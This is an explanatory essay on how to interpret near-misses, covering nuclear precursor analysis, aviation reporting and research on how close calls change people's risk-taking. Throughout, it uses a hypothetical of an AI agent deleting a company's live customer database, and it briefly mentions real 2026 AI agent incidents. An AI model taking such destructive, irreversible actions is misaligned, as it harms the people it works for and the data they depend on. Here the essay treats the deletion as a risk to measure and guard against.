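Suppose the staff have tested the backup by trying to restore the database 100 times and failed once, so *q* is 1%. The agent then deletes the database in one of its first ten jobs, and the backup works. One more success barely changes a record of 100 tests, so *q* falls only to 0.99%, but *p* rises from 1% to 1.82%. The risk therefore rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 5,600. This company is still far safer than the others and can reasonably say that its barrier worked, but it should conclude that the risk is higher than it thought.

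The forgotten copy doesn't count as a trial. It would if copies turned up at a steady but unknown rate, but once the reviewer knows that this one existed because an engineer forgot to tidy up, he should ask whether the next database will have a copy too. If the engineer now deletes her old files, as a careful person might, *q* rises to 100% for any database without a backup, and the near-miss will have made the next deletion more dangerous.

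The engineer who happened to glance at the log is harder to assess, since she might do it again. The reviewer can ask how often she looks. If she checks one job in ten, *q* is 90%, and the risk after one deletion in ten jobs is 1.64%. A reviewer who counted her catch as a success would estimate the risk at 0.61%. Many people treat any escape as if the tested backup had caused it.

The US aviation table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC)* classes a near-miss as critical when chance, rather than anything a pilot did, prevented the collision. The guideline for this grade is a gap of less than 100 feet. A separate grade covers events that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted, for which the guideline is usually a gap of less than 500 feet.

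People can also easily credit the wrong barrier for preventing an accident. Tamuz describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US scheme in which pilots report dangerous events. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. That distance was the intended barrier, and it had failed. The escapes showed that skilled pilots could sometimes recover, but gave no assurance that less skilled pilots would. The warning did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration, and nobody corrected the problem until after several accidents.

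### Why people can disagree about the same event

In 1990 Bier and Mosleh argued that a precursor that causes no accident is inherently ambiguous. As the National Academy of Engineering summarises their point, the precursor is a sign of risk and the absence of an accident is a sign of safety. In terms of the model, people who read a near-miss as a sign of vulnerability are looking at *p*, and those who read it as a sign of resilience are looking at *q*. Either group may be right about its own factor, but estimating the risk requires both.

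Organisations usually have very few events from which to judge whether a near-miss shows safety or danger. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, examine how organisations interpret rare events in their history. An organisation that has never had a major accident can learn from near-misses, which March and colleagues call "small histories" because they are fragments of what an accident would be like. But its members need both to agree on what a near-miss means and to be right about it, and these aims can conflict. A team that has to get back to work may settle on an account everyone can accept, such as that the safeguards held, without checking which safeguard prevented the accident. March and colleagues concede that the methods they observed guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge.

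The Academy also draws on their paper to explain why near-misses so often lead to no changes. People can dispute a repair more easily after a near-miss than after an accident, because nobody can prove that the harm would have happened. Most of that dispute is about *q*, which the parties can often investigate directly, for example by trying to restore the database from the backup or finding out who reads the log.

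### How nuclear regulators estimate *q*

The nuclear industry can't learn *q* by waiting for precursors to turn into meltdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to calculate it. In 1978, a review group had urged more use of operating data, and the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident reached a similar conclusion.

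The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators send the regulator reports of qualifying events, and a first screening removes about 85% of them. Analysts then use a risk model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core and the probability of each. They enter the failures that occurred as facts and use the model to calculate how likely the remaining failures were. They also consider whether the crew could have repaired or worked around the broken equipment. The result is *q* for that event, the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

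In this method, the analyst avoids outcome bias by assigning equipment that worked on the day the same chance of failure it would have had on any other day. If one emergency generator failed and the other started, the analysis still includes the second generator's usual chance of failure.

If the reactor shut down suddenly or lost its outside power, the analysts calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken or degraded but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the problem raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor only if the figure is at least one in a million, which is a narrower use of the word than in the rest of safety engineering. If the figure is at least one in a thousand, the NRC calls the event a significant precursor and includes it in reports to Congress.

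None of the events on the NRC's list of significant precursors damaged a reactor core (the list excludes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because it did). The estimated probability that each event would lead to core damage ranges from one in a thousand to four in ten. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry has the highest. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators had to cool it with pumps from other systems. Judging the events only by whether they damaged a core would rate that fire the same as events 400 times less likely to have done so.

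Counting near-misses can mislead because some add far more risk than others. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A plant could halve its number of near-misses and be little safer if it eliminated only trivial ones.

Hunter also reports no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors and takes this as a sign that oversight is working. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a test on so few events can easily miss a real change. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, matching the highest number in the programme's history, yet the ten-year test showed no statistically significant trend.

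### Davis-Besse

In 2002, inspectors found serious corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Nobody had been hurt and the core was intact. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. No later event on the list of precursors, which runs to July 2024, has reached that threshold.

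The figure covers several weaknesses that came to light on different dates.

- **The vessel.** Cracked nozzles and damage to the lid made it more likely that cooling water would escape.
- **The sump.** After a large leak, the plant would have to collect the lost water in a sump and pump it back, but debris could have clogged the screen.
- **The pumps.** The high-pressure pumps could have deteriorated while they recirculated that water.

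The first weakness made an accident more likely to begin, and the other two made it harder to stop. An analyst who graded each one separately, assuming everything else worked, would have underestimated the danger. The NRC's precursor programme has to include everything that was wrong at the same time, whereas another NRC programme grades the plant operator's failings individually.

With a 0.6% chance of core damage, the plant would almost certainly have come through unharmed whether or not the regulator worried, so the uneventful ending shows little about the risk. But an industry that accepted 100 conditions with that same risk would have about a 45% chance of at least one damaged core.

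### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The model depends on the reviewer hearing about the precursors. Suppose ten deletions occur in 100 jobs at the company where *q* is known to be 50%, but staff report only one. The reviewer estimates *p* at two in 200, or 1%, and puts the risk at 0.50%, the same as his starting estimate. If they had reported all ten, he would have put it at 2.75%.

Some incidents go unreported for ordinary reasons. Tamuz describes a near-miss between aircraft over La Guardia Airport that controllers didn't report because it didn't meet the formal definition of an operational error. Nuclear operators don't usually file a report when one of several parallel safety systems fails. One of the ten precursors that Hunter lists for 2024 came from an inspection finding and had no event report.

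Sometimes people report a near-miss only within their own company. At Davis-Besse in 1977, a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The plant's managers recorded the event and learned from it, but told nobody outside. A year and a half later, a valve that stuck in the same way contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, killing everyone on board.

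The number of reported near-misses can rise without any increase in danger. Pilots who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System get limited immunity from penalties, and Tamuz warns that the number of voluntary reports rises and falls with such incentives. Automatic monitoring gives more reliable counts but less insight into why something went wrong.

The model also assumes that *p* and *q* stay the same from one job to the next. Suppose the ten deletions in the table were harmless because an employee checked every job and reversed the mistakes. Impressed by the record, the company drops the checks. Its estimate of *p* is still 5.5%, but its estimate of *q* depended on the employee's work. If the company knows nothing about how deletions end without her, that estimate goes back to 50%. The estimated risk rises from 0.46% to 2.75%, although the agent hasn't changed. If the company had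 replaced the agent and kept the employee, it would have had to start again with *p* instead. The same problem applies to the AI agent incidents of 2026 wherever a developer has since changed the agent or its safeguards.

Srivastava and Sah rely on the related assumption that the chance of a failure doesn't depend on how much the system does without human approval. They acknowledge that this can be wrong. Developers may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, which would make failures rarer, or the system may handle so many more decisions that it meets more unusual cases.

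Finally, barriers can fail together. If a company has two barriers that each fail one time in ten, both will fail one time in 100 only if the failures are independent. If half of the first barrier's failures have a cause that also disables the second, both will fail at least one time in 20. PocketOS seemed to have this problem when it lost its live database and its backups at once.

At the Salem plant in 1983, two circuit breakers should each have shut the reactor down automatically. Both failed because the same part had jammed in each, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. The same thing happened three days later. A reviewer who had multiplied the two breakers' failure rates would have considered one such event very unlikely and two in a week almost impossible.

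Overlapping failures can also go unnoticed at the time. In an example from the NRC, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it could not have worked since the previous test. The other generator had been out of service for maintenance for five days of that month, so the plant had neither generator during those days, and nobody knew. Analysts look for such overlaps by comparing event reports from the same plant, usually going back no more than a year.

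Records of precursors can show that barriers depend on each other before an accident does. The National Academy of Engineering notes that linked failures will appear together more often than a model that treats them as independent predicts. If two barriers each failed in ten of the last 100 precursors, independent failures would have coincided about once. If they coincided five times, the company should stop multiplying the two failure rates to estimate the risk and look for the common cause, even if nobody was hurt any of those times.

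## Why do people take more risk after a harmless near-miss?

After the customer records are restored, the manager in the database story must choose between the agent and an engineer for another job. If all she has learned is that the agent deleted the wrong database and that a forgotten copy happened to exist, she should be warier of the agent than before. But Dillon and Tinsley found in 2008 that people who know of an earlier lucky escape tend to take more risk than those who don't. They attribute this to felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems to a person, as distinct from the probability the person has been given. A simpler, competing explanation is that people who have seen a system survive have some reason to trust it.

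### The lucky project manager

Dillon and Tinsley first tested for outcome bias by asking students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a success and a near-miss, but significantly lower after a failure. In their summary for *Management Insights* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley add that participants thought the manager more deserving of a promotion after a near-miss than after a failure.

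The managers made the same decisions, so the difference between their ratings after a near-miss and after a failure is outcome bias. We can't tell from the ratings whether people judged the lucky manager too kindly or the unlucky one too harshly.

The similar ratings after a near-miss and a success are also worrying because a near-miss, like a failure, reveals a hazard, while an uneventful success does not. Participants could have marked the manager down for not finding the problem sooner, even though the mission survived, but apparently few did. Dillon and Tinsley describe this as a lost chance to learn, because nobody holds the manager accountable or collects the data that might reduce the next risk. If he is also promoted, he will make bigger decisions believing that his methods work.

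### Choosing the riskier option

In Dillon and Tinsley's next experiments, participants made the risky decision themselves. The published materials show that everyone in one experiment saw the same data about past failures, and one group also read a final paragraph about near-misses. In a computer task, participants entered each day's operations for a vehicle and had estimates of the damage its wheels could suffer.

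People with the near-miss information chose the riskier alternative more often, perceived less risk, and felt more confident of success. Dillon and Tinsley had a real case in mind, the foam debris that regularly struck space shuttles before the loss of Columbia.

The comparison is clean because what the two groups in that experiment read differed by only one paragraph. But the participants only read about a near-miss. Someone who has lived through one may react more strongly or remember being frightened.

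### Flood insurance and hurricanes

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) looked for the same effect in household decisions. In their first study, people with information about an earlier near-miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to a press release on Newswise, some of them chose less cover than people without the information, and some chose none.

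The researchers found this in the general population and among people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters, whom the press release calls experts. If "interest" is the more accurate word, the result shows that familiarity with the subject gives little protection against the effect, but the finding may not apply to the engineers and underwriters who assess floods for a living.

In the second study, participants had to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the stated probability that it would do damage. People who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to leave, and Dillon and colleagues report that the near-miss information still had a strong effect.

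Varying the probability was a useful check because an experiment with only one figure might by chance have picked the one at which people are easiest to sway. Most people will stay if a storm has a 1% chance of doing damage and leave if it has a 90% chance, whatever happened last time. The variation also makes it harder to argue that participants were reassured because nobody had told them how serious the danger was.

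### Felt risk and stated risk

The database story illustrates the proposed mechanism. The manager knows that about one job in 500 permanently loses live data. After the deletion, the records are back by lunch, so she remembers the episode as one that went well, much as the NASA staff rated the lucky project manager like the successful one. When she next considers using the agent, that memory makes the job seem less dangerous than before. She still puts the odds of permanent loss at one in 500, but she decides by how dangerous the job feels, so she now approves one that would have worried her a month ago.

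Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the two kinds of risk come from different kinds of thinking. Associative processing links a situation to similar ones and to the feelings that go with them, while rule-based processing applies explicit rules, such as those of arithmetic. A good ending changes the associations immediately, but it changes the calculated probability only if the person recalculates it. They present this account as speculation, and their experiments did not test it directly.

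Dillon and Tinsley measured perceived risk as well as choices. Near-miss information lowered perceived risk, and the lower perceived risk accounted for the riskier choices. The participants did not necessarily think failure was less probable, however. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were simply updating that probability in light of new data, and concluded that the change was mainly in how they perceived the risk.

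*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), a later paper by the same two researchers, reports an experiment in which some participants learned that an earlier hurricane had narrowly missed and done no harm. They were less likely to protect themselves than people who had no such information or people whose near-miss came with a conspicuous reminder of harm. The researchers also measured each person's willingness to take risks and general optimism. Willingness to take risks did not differ across the groups, so it does not explain their different decisions. Optimism did differ, and it statistically accounted for part or all of the effect on decisions.

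This result supports the idea that a feeling is involved, because someone who has merely worked out that her house is sturdier than average has no reason to become more optimistic in general. But the researchers measured optimism and perceived risk without manipulating them directly. The statistics would look much the same if people first concluded that they were safe and then felt more optimistic and less threatened as a result.

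The researchers' descriptions of the effect are also somewhat in tension. Participants in the 2008 experiments were more confident of success, and Dillon told Newswise that after a near-miss good outcomes "may come to be seen as more of a sure thing". Confidence that something will succeed is hard to distinguish from a belief that it probably won't fail. People who become more confident but report the same probability may hold two inconsistent views, as the theory predicts. Or they may have changed their minds about the probability but repeated the official figure because they took the question as a test of memory.

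### Could the participants have been right?

Suppose a forecaster gives the houses in a town a 20% chance of serious damage from a coming storm. Half the houses are sturdy, with a 5% chance of damage, and half are fragile, with a 35% chance, but the owners don't know which kind they have. One owner's house has come through three similar storms unharmed. A sturdy house would come through all three 86% of the time, and a fragile one 27% of the time. She should therefore think it 76% likely that her house is sturdy, and estimate her risk of damage from the coming storm at about 12%.

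That difference could change her decision. If insurance against a $10,000 loss costs $1,500, it saves money on average when the risk is 20% (an expected loss of $2,000), but not when it is 12% (about $1,200). An owner who drops her insurance after three escapes may therefore have reasoned soundly. Because insurance and evacuation are yes-or-no decisions, a small, sensible change in belief can also change many people's choices at once if they were nearly indifferent before.

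This defence suits the homeowner better than the manager, because the deletion gave the manager reason to trust the agent less. If the homeowner already has a reliable storm forecast, having survived earlier storms gives her no similar reason for concern. In the terms of the previous section, she already knows *p*, and surviving can only lower her estimate of *q*.

How much a homeowner can learn from a near-miss depends on what saved her house. According to Newswise, the 2011 paper mentions natural near-misses such as a chance arrangement of trees that protects a house from a mudslide, and a hurricane that turns away from a city at the last moment. The trees may still be there for the next mudslide. But a hurricane that never arrived did not test the house, so the owner has learned nothing about whether her roof would hold. At most, she has learned something about how often storms turn away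 or how often forecasters give false alarms.

Changing the stated probability does not remove this problem. Whether the forecaster says 10% or 40%, a participant can believe that the figure describes an average house and that hers has proved better than average. The researchers could remove the problem by telling participants that the figure already accounts for the earlier storms, or that what happened in those storms was unrelated to the strength of the house. A participant who believed either statement would have no reason to estimate her risk below the stated figure.

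The best argument against the innocent explanation is therefore that participants did not necessarily lower their probability estimates. If they had inferred that the vehicle or the house was unusually safe, they should have reported a lower chance of failure. This is good evidence if the estimates were sincere, but weaker if people were repeating a number they had just read. The two papers make a strong case that news of a harmless near-miss makes people bolder. They make a weaker case that this boldness is a mistake, and the evidence for that is strongest where participants knew that only chance had saved them and that the same chance would not help again.

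### Known odds and real money

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, used a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of them black. In each of 18 rounds, a participant without insurance lost 18 units of experimental money if the wheel stopped on black, so the fair price of insurance was one unit. A near-loss was a stop on either field next to black. Participants could see the odds, which were the same on every spin, so a near-loss gave them no information about the next spin. At the end, the researchers picked one round and paid each participant for it at 0.80 euros per unit.

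They divided 160 people into buyers and sellers of insurance and ran the experiment in three versions. In two of them, participants stated the price at which they would trade, and a randomly chosen price determined whether they did, so nobody could gain by misstating what the insurance was worth to them. In one of these two versions, participants also saw the prices others had stated. In the third version, people traded with one another in a market. The table shows how much higher or lower prices were after a near-loss than after an ordinary spin. A higher price means more caution, because buyers offered more for protection or sellers asked more to give it up.

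| Version | Change in buyers' offers (units) | Change in sellers' demands (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Random price, others' prices hidden | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Random price, others' prices visible | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Market | +0.23 | +0.14 |

Buyers and sellers in the market both shifted towards caution, but only the buyers' shift was statistically significant by the usual standard, and the sellers' was borderline. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that near-losses had no significant effect on how individuals valued insurance, and that people in the market were probably reacting to uncertainty about what others would do. They acknowledge that seeing other people's prices may also have contributed.

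The experiment gives reason not to assume that every close call makes people reckless, but it can't rule out an effect on individuals. Only 16 buyers took part in the version where others' prices were hidden. Given the margin of error, a near-loss could have lowered their offers by as much as 0.4 units, about a fifth of their usual offer, or raised them slightly. A near-loss on a wheel is also an unusual kind of near-miss, because no hazard develops and then fails to cause harm, and the participant has no plan or equipment to feel reassured about.

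Another gambling study found that small details can change even the direction of the effect. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* (Wu, van Dijk and colleagues, 2017) used a spinner with segments for wins, losses and no change. In the first of two experiments, 51 University of Cambridge students bet between 10 and 90 pence on each of 76 spins, and their pay depended partly on the results. After each spin, they rated how lucky they felt. Students lost no money when the spinner stopped on a blank segment, but they felt luckier when it stopped just beside a heavy penalty than when it stopped far from one. A second experiment with 104 people also found that near-losses increased feelings of luck.

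As Heinrich and colleagues summarise the results, players bet more cautiously when the spinner stopped just short of the penalty and more boldly when it stopped just past it. The odds had not changed in either case, so the players had no legitimate reason to bet differently. This is probably the clearest evidence that a close call can change behaviour through feelings alone, although the students had answered an advertisement for people with some interest in gambling. Heinrich's team found, after the fact, that most near-losses in their own study had stopped short of the penalty, which may be why their participants showed no sign of boldness.

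### How general is the effect?

How people respond after a near-miss can depend on how their options are worded. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) found that people with an earlier near-miss chose safer responses significantly more often when the researchers worded the options as gains. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA article for workplace safety professionals, therefore goes too far when it calls the research "unequivocal" and says that people are much more likely to find near-misses reassuring than alarming.

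Most of the research on reassurance also comes from one small group of researchers. Dillon and Tinsley's 2015 experiment reproduced the main hurricane finding, but they were testing their own theory. Other teams' insurance and gambling experiments changed the task too much to confirm or refute the original results. None of these experiments is a direct replication, in which independent researchers give new participants the original scenario, and there may be none for either the 2008 or the 2011 studies.

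Heinrich and colleagues note that the earlier experiments relied on hypothetical scenarios. That is true of the hurricane studies, where participants risked nothing by choosing to stay at home. It may not be entirely true of the 2008 paper, whose published materials describe payoffs to students. Either way, nobody in these experiments had to pay a real premium or spend a night in a shelter. People may rely on a vague feeling of safety when a mistake would do them little harm, and think harder when their own house is at stake. But they may also find it easier to be prudent when insurance costs nothing.

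Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Heinrich and colleagues cite field data, published by Kunreuther and others in 1978, suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their insurance lapse. But Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning after an earlier miss. They studied evacuation during Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina in 1996, and during Hurricane Fran later that year.

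US flood insurance records even show people becoming more careful after a flood that spared them. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the number of policies jumps in the year after a flood and then steadily falls back to its earlier level. In communities that had not flooded but received the same television stations as those that had, the increase was a third as large. Residents there had presumably seen pictures of their neighbours' ruined houses, whereas participants in the flood-insurance experiment had read about a harmless escape. Gallagher concludes that the pattern fits a model in which people learn from floods but forget them or know little about past ones, so a household may also drop its insurance simply because the last flood no longer comes to mind.

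## When do people read a near-miss as a warning?

The flood insurance records show that people sometimes become more careful after a disaster that spared them. The researchers who found that escaping harm makes people bolder have also studied cases where it makes them warier. They say the response depends largely on whether people remember the event as a disaster that did not happen or as one that almost did.

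### Two memos about one escape

Tinsley and colleagues tested how people read near-misses using decisions about household evacuation before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and made riskier choices, such as skipping protective measures. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged people to protect themselves. The pattern held among people with different levels of real expertise in the hazard.

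Using three settings was sensible because each precaution has different drawbacks. A family that evacuates has to leave home and find somewhere to sleep, a passenger who cancels a cruise loses a holiday, and a company that stops drilling loses production. If the effect had appeared only with evacuation, it might have had more to do with how people feel about leaving home than with how they interpret near-misses.

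In the database story, the manager's staff might read in a memo that the agent deleted the customer database on Tuesday morning and that the company had every record back by lunch. Or they might read that the agent deleted a database with no backup, and that the records would have been lost permanently if an engineer had remembered to delete a leftover copy. Both memos are true, but the evidence from Tinsley and colleagues suggests that readers of the first would be more willing to approve the next job.

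But only the second memo mentions that there was no backup, so its readers have good reason to be more worried. The same issue arises in the research. Dillon writes that a near-miss that highlights the possible harm "adds information" that counteracts the reassurance. If two otherwise similar groups have the same facts and one is more cautious on average, at least one group has misjudged the danger. But if only one group knows about the possible harm, both may be reasoning well from what they know. To show that wording alone changes decisions, a study therefore has to give both groups the same facts.

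It also matters whether a vulnerable near-miss makes people more careful than they would be without a near-miss. According to Dillon's summary of the research, people who see their experience as a resilient near-miss protect themselves less than people who don't, and people with vulnerable near-miss information protect themselves more than people with resilient information.

Suppose that 60% of people with no near-miss in mind would evacuate, but only 40% would after a harmless escape. If 60% evacuate after a vulnerable near-miss, both of Dillon's comparisons hold, but the alarming details have only cancelled the reassurance. If 75% evacuate, people have taken the event as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley's 2015 hurricane experiment also leaves it unclear which of these happens, because its main finding was about the harmless escape rather than the near-miss with a reminder of harm.

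This difference matters for the manager because the deletion should have made her warier. If a memo only stops the good outcome from reassuring her, she will be no more careful than if she had never heard of the deletion.

In a second experiment in 2015, Dillon and Tinsley tested messages about a hazard's risk that were meant to offset the effect of earlier near-misses. Their first experiment suggests that optimism is part of the reason for this effect. If so, offsetting it could be difficult, because an optimistic person can accept an official risk figure and still feel just as safe. Dillon makes a similar point about public warnings. People who have experienced different near-misses will evaluate the same facts about cost and probability differently, so those facts may not be enough to make them act.

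### Why "almost" is alarming

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey analysed the word "almost" in a 1990 paper on close counterfactuals, alternatives to reality that nearly happened. They distinguished two ways of judging how likely an outcome was. People judge its disposition from what they knew before the episode began, and its propensity from what they saw during it. They say something almost happened when they attribute a strong propensity to it, whatever the odds were at the start.

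A weak football team that leads until the last minute and then loses almost won, even though nobody gave it a chance. This isn't true of a favourite that trails throughout, although it probably should have won. In the same way, the manager's initial risk of one in 500 sounds remote, but once the agent had deleted the database, the permanent loss of the records seemed to be under way. Readers of a memo that gives only the one-in-500 figure, which describes the disposition, will have little sense that anything almost happened.

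Visible harm is one such cue. A homeowner whose house is untouched has to imagine what the storm might have done to it. If the roof next door has collapsed, she can see that the storm was strong enough to do that, and only has to imagine the same happening to hers. Dillon says that harm leads people to associate the event with vulnerability, while an escape without any damage can make the hazard itself seem less threatening.

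Closeness can also mislead. In 1998, the Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen found that when people judged, after an event, how probable a different outcome had been, they relied heavily on how close that outcome seemed. After a narrow result, people sometimes rated the outcome that had not happened as more probable than the one that had. This error differs from hindsight bias, which inflates the probability of what happened.

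Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to come ashore anywhere along 200 miles of coast and destroys everything within 20 miles of its centre. A town in the middle of that coast has a 20% chance of destruction. If the next storm's path is just as random, the chance is still 20% whether the last storm landed 25 miles away or 90, even though 25 miles feels like a much narrower escape. The nearer storm is useful evidence only about something the town was unsure of, such as how far the damage extends or whether its roofs can withstand strong wind.

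The same is true of the forgotten copy. Suppose the engineer had planned to delete it that afternoon. People retelling the story would include that detail because it shows that the escape depended on a few hours' timing. But the engineer's plans for this copy hardly affect the risk to the next database.

The two accounts of why a vulnerable near-miss is alarming differ somewhat. Teigen's participants changed their judgments of probability. Dillon believes near-misses mainly change how people remember a hazard and how dangerous its consequences seem, rather than how likely they think it is. Both could be true, since a collapsed roof next door shows the danger is serious and makes it seem close. Researchers could separate the two by asking people how likely damage is, how severe it would probably be, and how worried they are.

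A close call may also leave people feeling lucky, as the students in the spinner experiments did. People can feel lucky whether they read the near-miss as a warning or as a sign of safety. Someone who puts the outcome down to luck accepts that things could easily have gone wrong, while someone who believes they are a lucky person expects things to go right again.

### Some people are more easily alarmed

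The details of the event are only part of the explanation, because people also differ in how they tend to interpret near-misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire to measure this tendency, the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale. The researchers gave 21 draft items to 298 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept the ten that worked best, using a statistical method that estimates how well each item separates people with a stronger tendency from people with a weaker one.

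To check that the new scale did not simply measure a known trait, the researchers compared its scores with people's willingness to take risks and with their locus of control, which is how far they believe their own actions determine what happens to them. They report that the scale measures something distinct from both. The scores also predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario involving a near-miss.

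This is good evidence that the same description can reassure one reader and alarm another. It is weaker evidence of a fixed trait, because a person might score as easily alarmed only because they have lived through a bad flood. The test of prediction also used a scenario, so it doesn't show that high scorers buy more insurance or leave home sooner when a storm is coming.

Gamblers betting their own money show a similar split. In *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012) examined casino roulette players who had almost won. After a number narrowly missed, some players became less likely to bet on it and others became more likely to, though the miss gave them no information about the next spin. These were near-wins rather than narrow escapes from harm, but they illustrate a problem with reporting only averages. If a near-miss makes 30% of people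 bolder and another 30% equally more careful, the average will not change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that near-misses have no effect.

### Hurricane Dorian

In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to strike the east coast of Florida. During the five days when the storm was approaching, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas by telephone for *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*. The storm reached Category 5, the highest on the scale, and then turned away without making landfall in Florida. Several months later, the researchers questioned 255 of the same people again.

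The researchers compared four measures of how people saw the risk of flooding at home: how worried they were, how concerned they were about the consequences, how likely they thought a flood was in any given year, and how much they thought repairs would cost. All four fell, but only the fall in worry, from an average of 2.6 to 2.4, was statistically significant. That is a small change, and weak evidence when the other three tests found no significant change. If nothing had changed and the measures were independent, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

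It is also unclear whether the near-miss caused the fall in worry. The first survey took place during an emergency, and people would probably have become less worried once it ended, whatever the outcome. De Wolf and colleagues interpret the result partly as a sign that people worry more during extreme weather. To isolate the effect of the near-miss, researchers would need to know how worried the same people were before the storm formed, or compare them with similar people whom Dorian never threatened.

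Another survey suggests that such worry may fade anyway. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* surveyed a representative sample of people in Florida and Texas repeatedly over five years and found that they mostly thought about the risk from tropical storms in terms of recent storms or ones they expected soon. If so, worry about flooding might have fallen by the second Dorian survey even if the escape had reassured nobody.

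The Dorian survey supports the distinction between felt risk and stated risk. Four in five respondents thought their home had at least a one-in-100 chance of flooding in any year, which adds up to about 26% over 30 years. Yet 54% said the probability was too low for them to be concerned about the consequences. As the hurricane strengthened, people reported more worry and concern, but their estimates of the yearly probability did not change with its wind speed. That was reasonable, since one storm's wind speed is weak evidence of how often a house floods.

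One in four respondents did not know that Hurricane Dorian could affect their area, so some may not have experienced it as a near-miss at all. People whose homes had flooded before were more likely than others to become less worried and less concerned. This was also unexpected, because they should have stayed worried if past harm made them see Dorian as a disaster that almost happened. They were also more worried in general, so their worry may have had more room to decrease.

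The survey found that 55% of respondents overestimated the cost of repairs and 23% underestimated it. These figures don't show that worrying a little less did respondents good, because de Wolf and colleagues calculated the correct cost from the path that Dorian actually took, which missed Florida. A resident who correctly estimated the cost of the flood that forecasters were warning about could therefore count as having overestimated the damage merely because the hurricane turned away. Judging the estimate that way would be a form of outcome bias.

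### Let-downs and wake-up calls

*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compared residents' views and plans before and after a wildfire narrowly missed their community, and found that the same people can respond in both ways. Perceived risk fell significantly, as the hurricane experiments would predict, but residents became more likely to say that they would take nine measures to protect themselves. The paper calls these simultaneous reactions "let-downs" and "wake-up calls".

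Here, residents who perceived less risk planned to do more about it. This fits poorly with Dillon and Tinsley's explanation based on felt risk, which implies that they should plan to do less.

The residents may have been right on both counts. A fire that burns the land around a community leaves less fuel for the next one, so the risk may really have fallen for a while, and the residents may also have learned which precautions they lacked. Or planning the work may have made them feel safer. In the Florida and Texas survey, the researchers similarly think that preparing for storms may lower people's sense of personal risk. Intending to clear the brush around a house is also easier than clearing it, and people may feel they ought to say they will when a researcher asks soon after a fire.

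Evacuation records would be more convincing than intentions, because leaving home takes time and money. According to Dillon, Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect in 1996 and concluded that people's unnecessary evacuations for Hurricane Bertha played only a minor part in their decisions about Hurricane Fran. But we may not learn much from this about resilient near-misses. A family that evacuated unnecessarily may trust the forecasters less without thinking that hurricanes are harmless, while a family that stayed and came through unharmed may conclude that its house is safe. Studies of false alarms and harmless escapes can therefore have different results without contradicting each other.

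According to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, evidence from after Hurricane Irma, which struck Florida in 2017, indicates that a close call may also give people a greater sense of personal responsibility but less confidence that they can cope. These people have taken the warning seriously, but they may still do nothing because they doubt that anything they do will help.

The freezing-rain study also used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the answers in a set of data depend on one another, to estimate how households would respond as mild experiences accumulate. Among households that had suffered little disruption, the estimated chance of a strong tendency to treat such storms as normal was 1% for those with little or no experience of them, 17% after limited experience and 75% after repeated experience. For the last group, the estimated chance of high perceived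 risk was only 1%.

The researchers do not consider this simple complacency. Preparedness did not fall much, and households that had repeatedly experienced mild storms were more likely to know what to do than to see a reason to do it. The figures are model estimates and do not follow the same families over time, so location or income could explain some of the difference. Still, they suggest that many uneventful winters may weaken the effect of a single vivid warning.

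People rarely interpret near-misses alone. Dillon notes that households decide how to prepare partly by watching their neighbours. She says researchers still need to find out which interpretation prevails when some members of a group remember a resilient near-miss and others a vulnerable one. In a company, the prevailing interpretation could depend on who writes the memo about the event.

### When alarm is the wrong response

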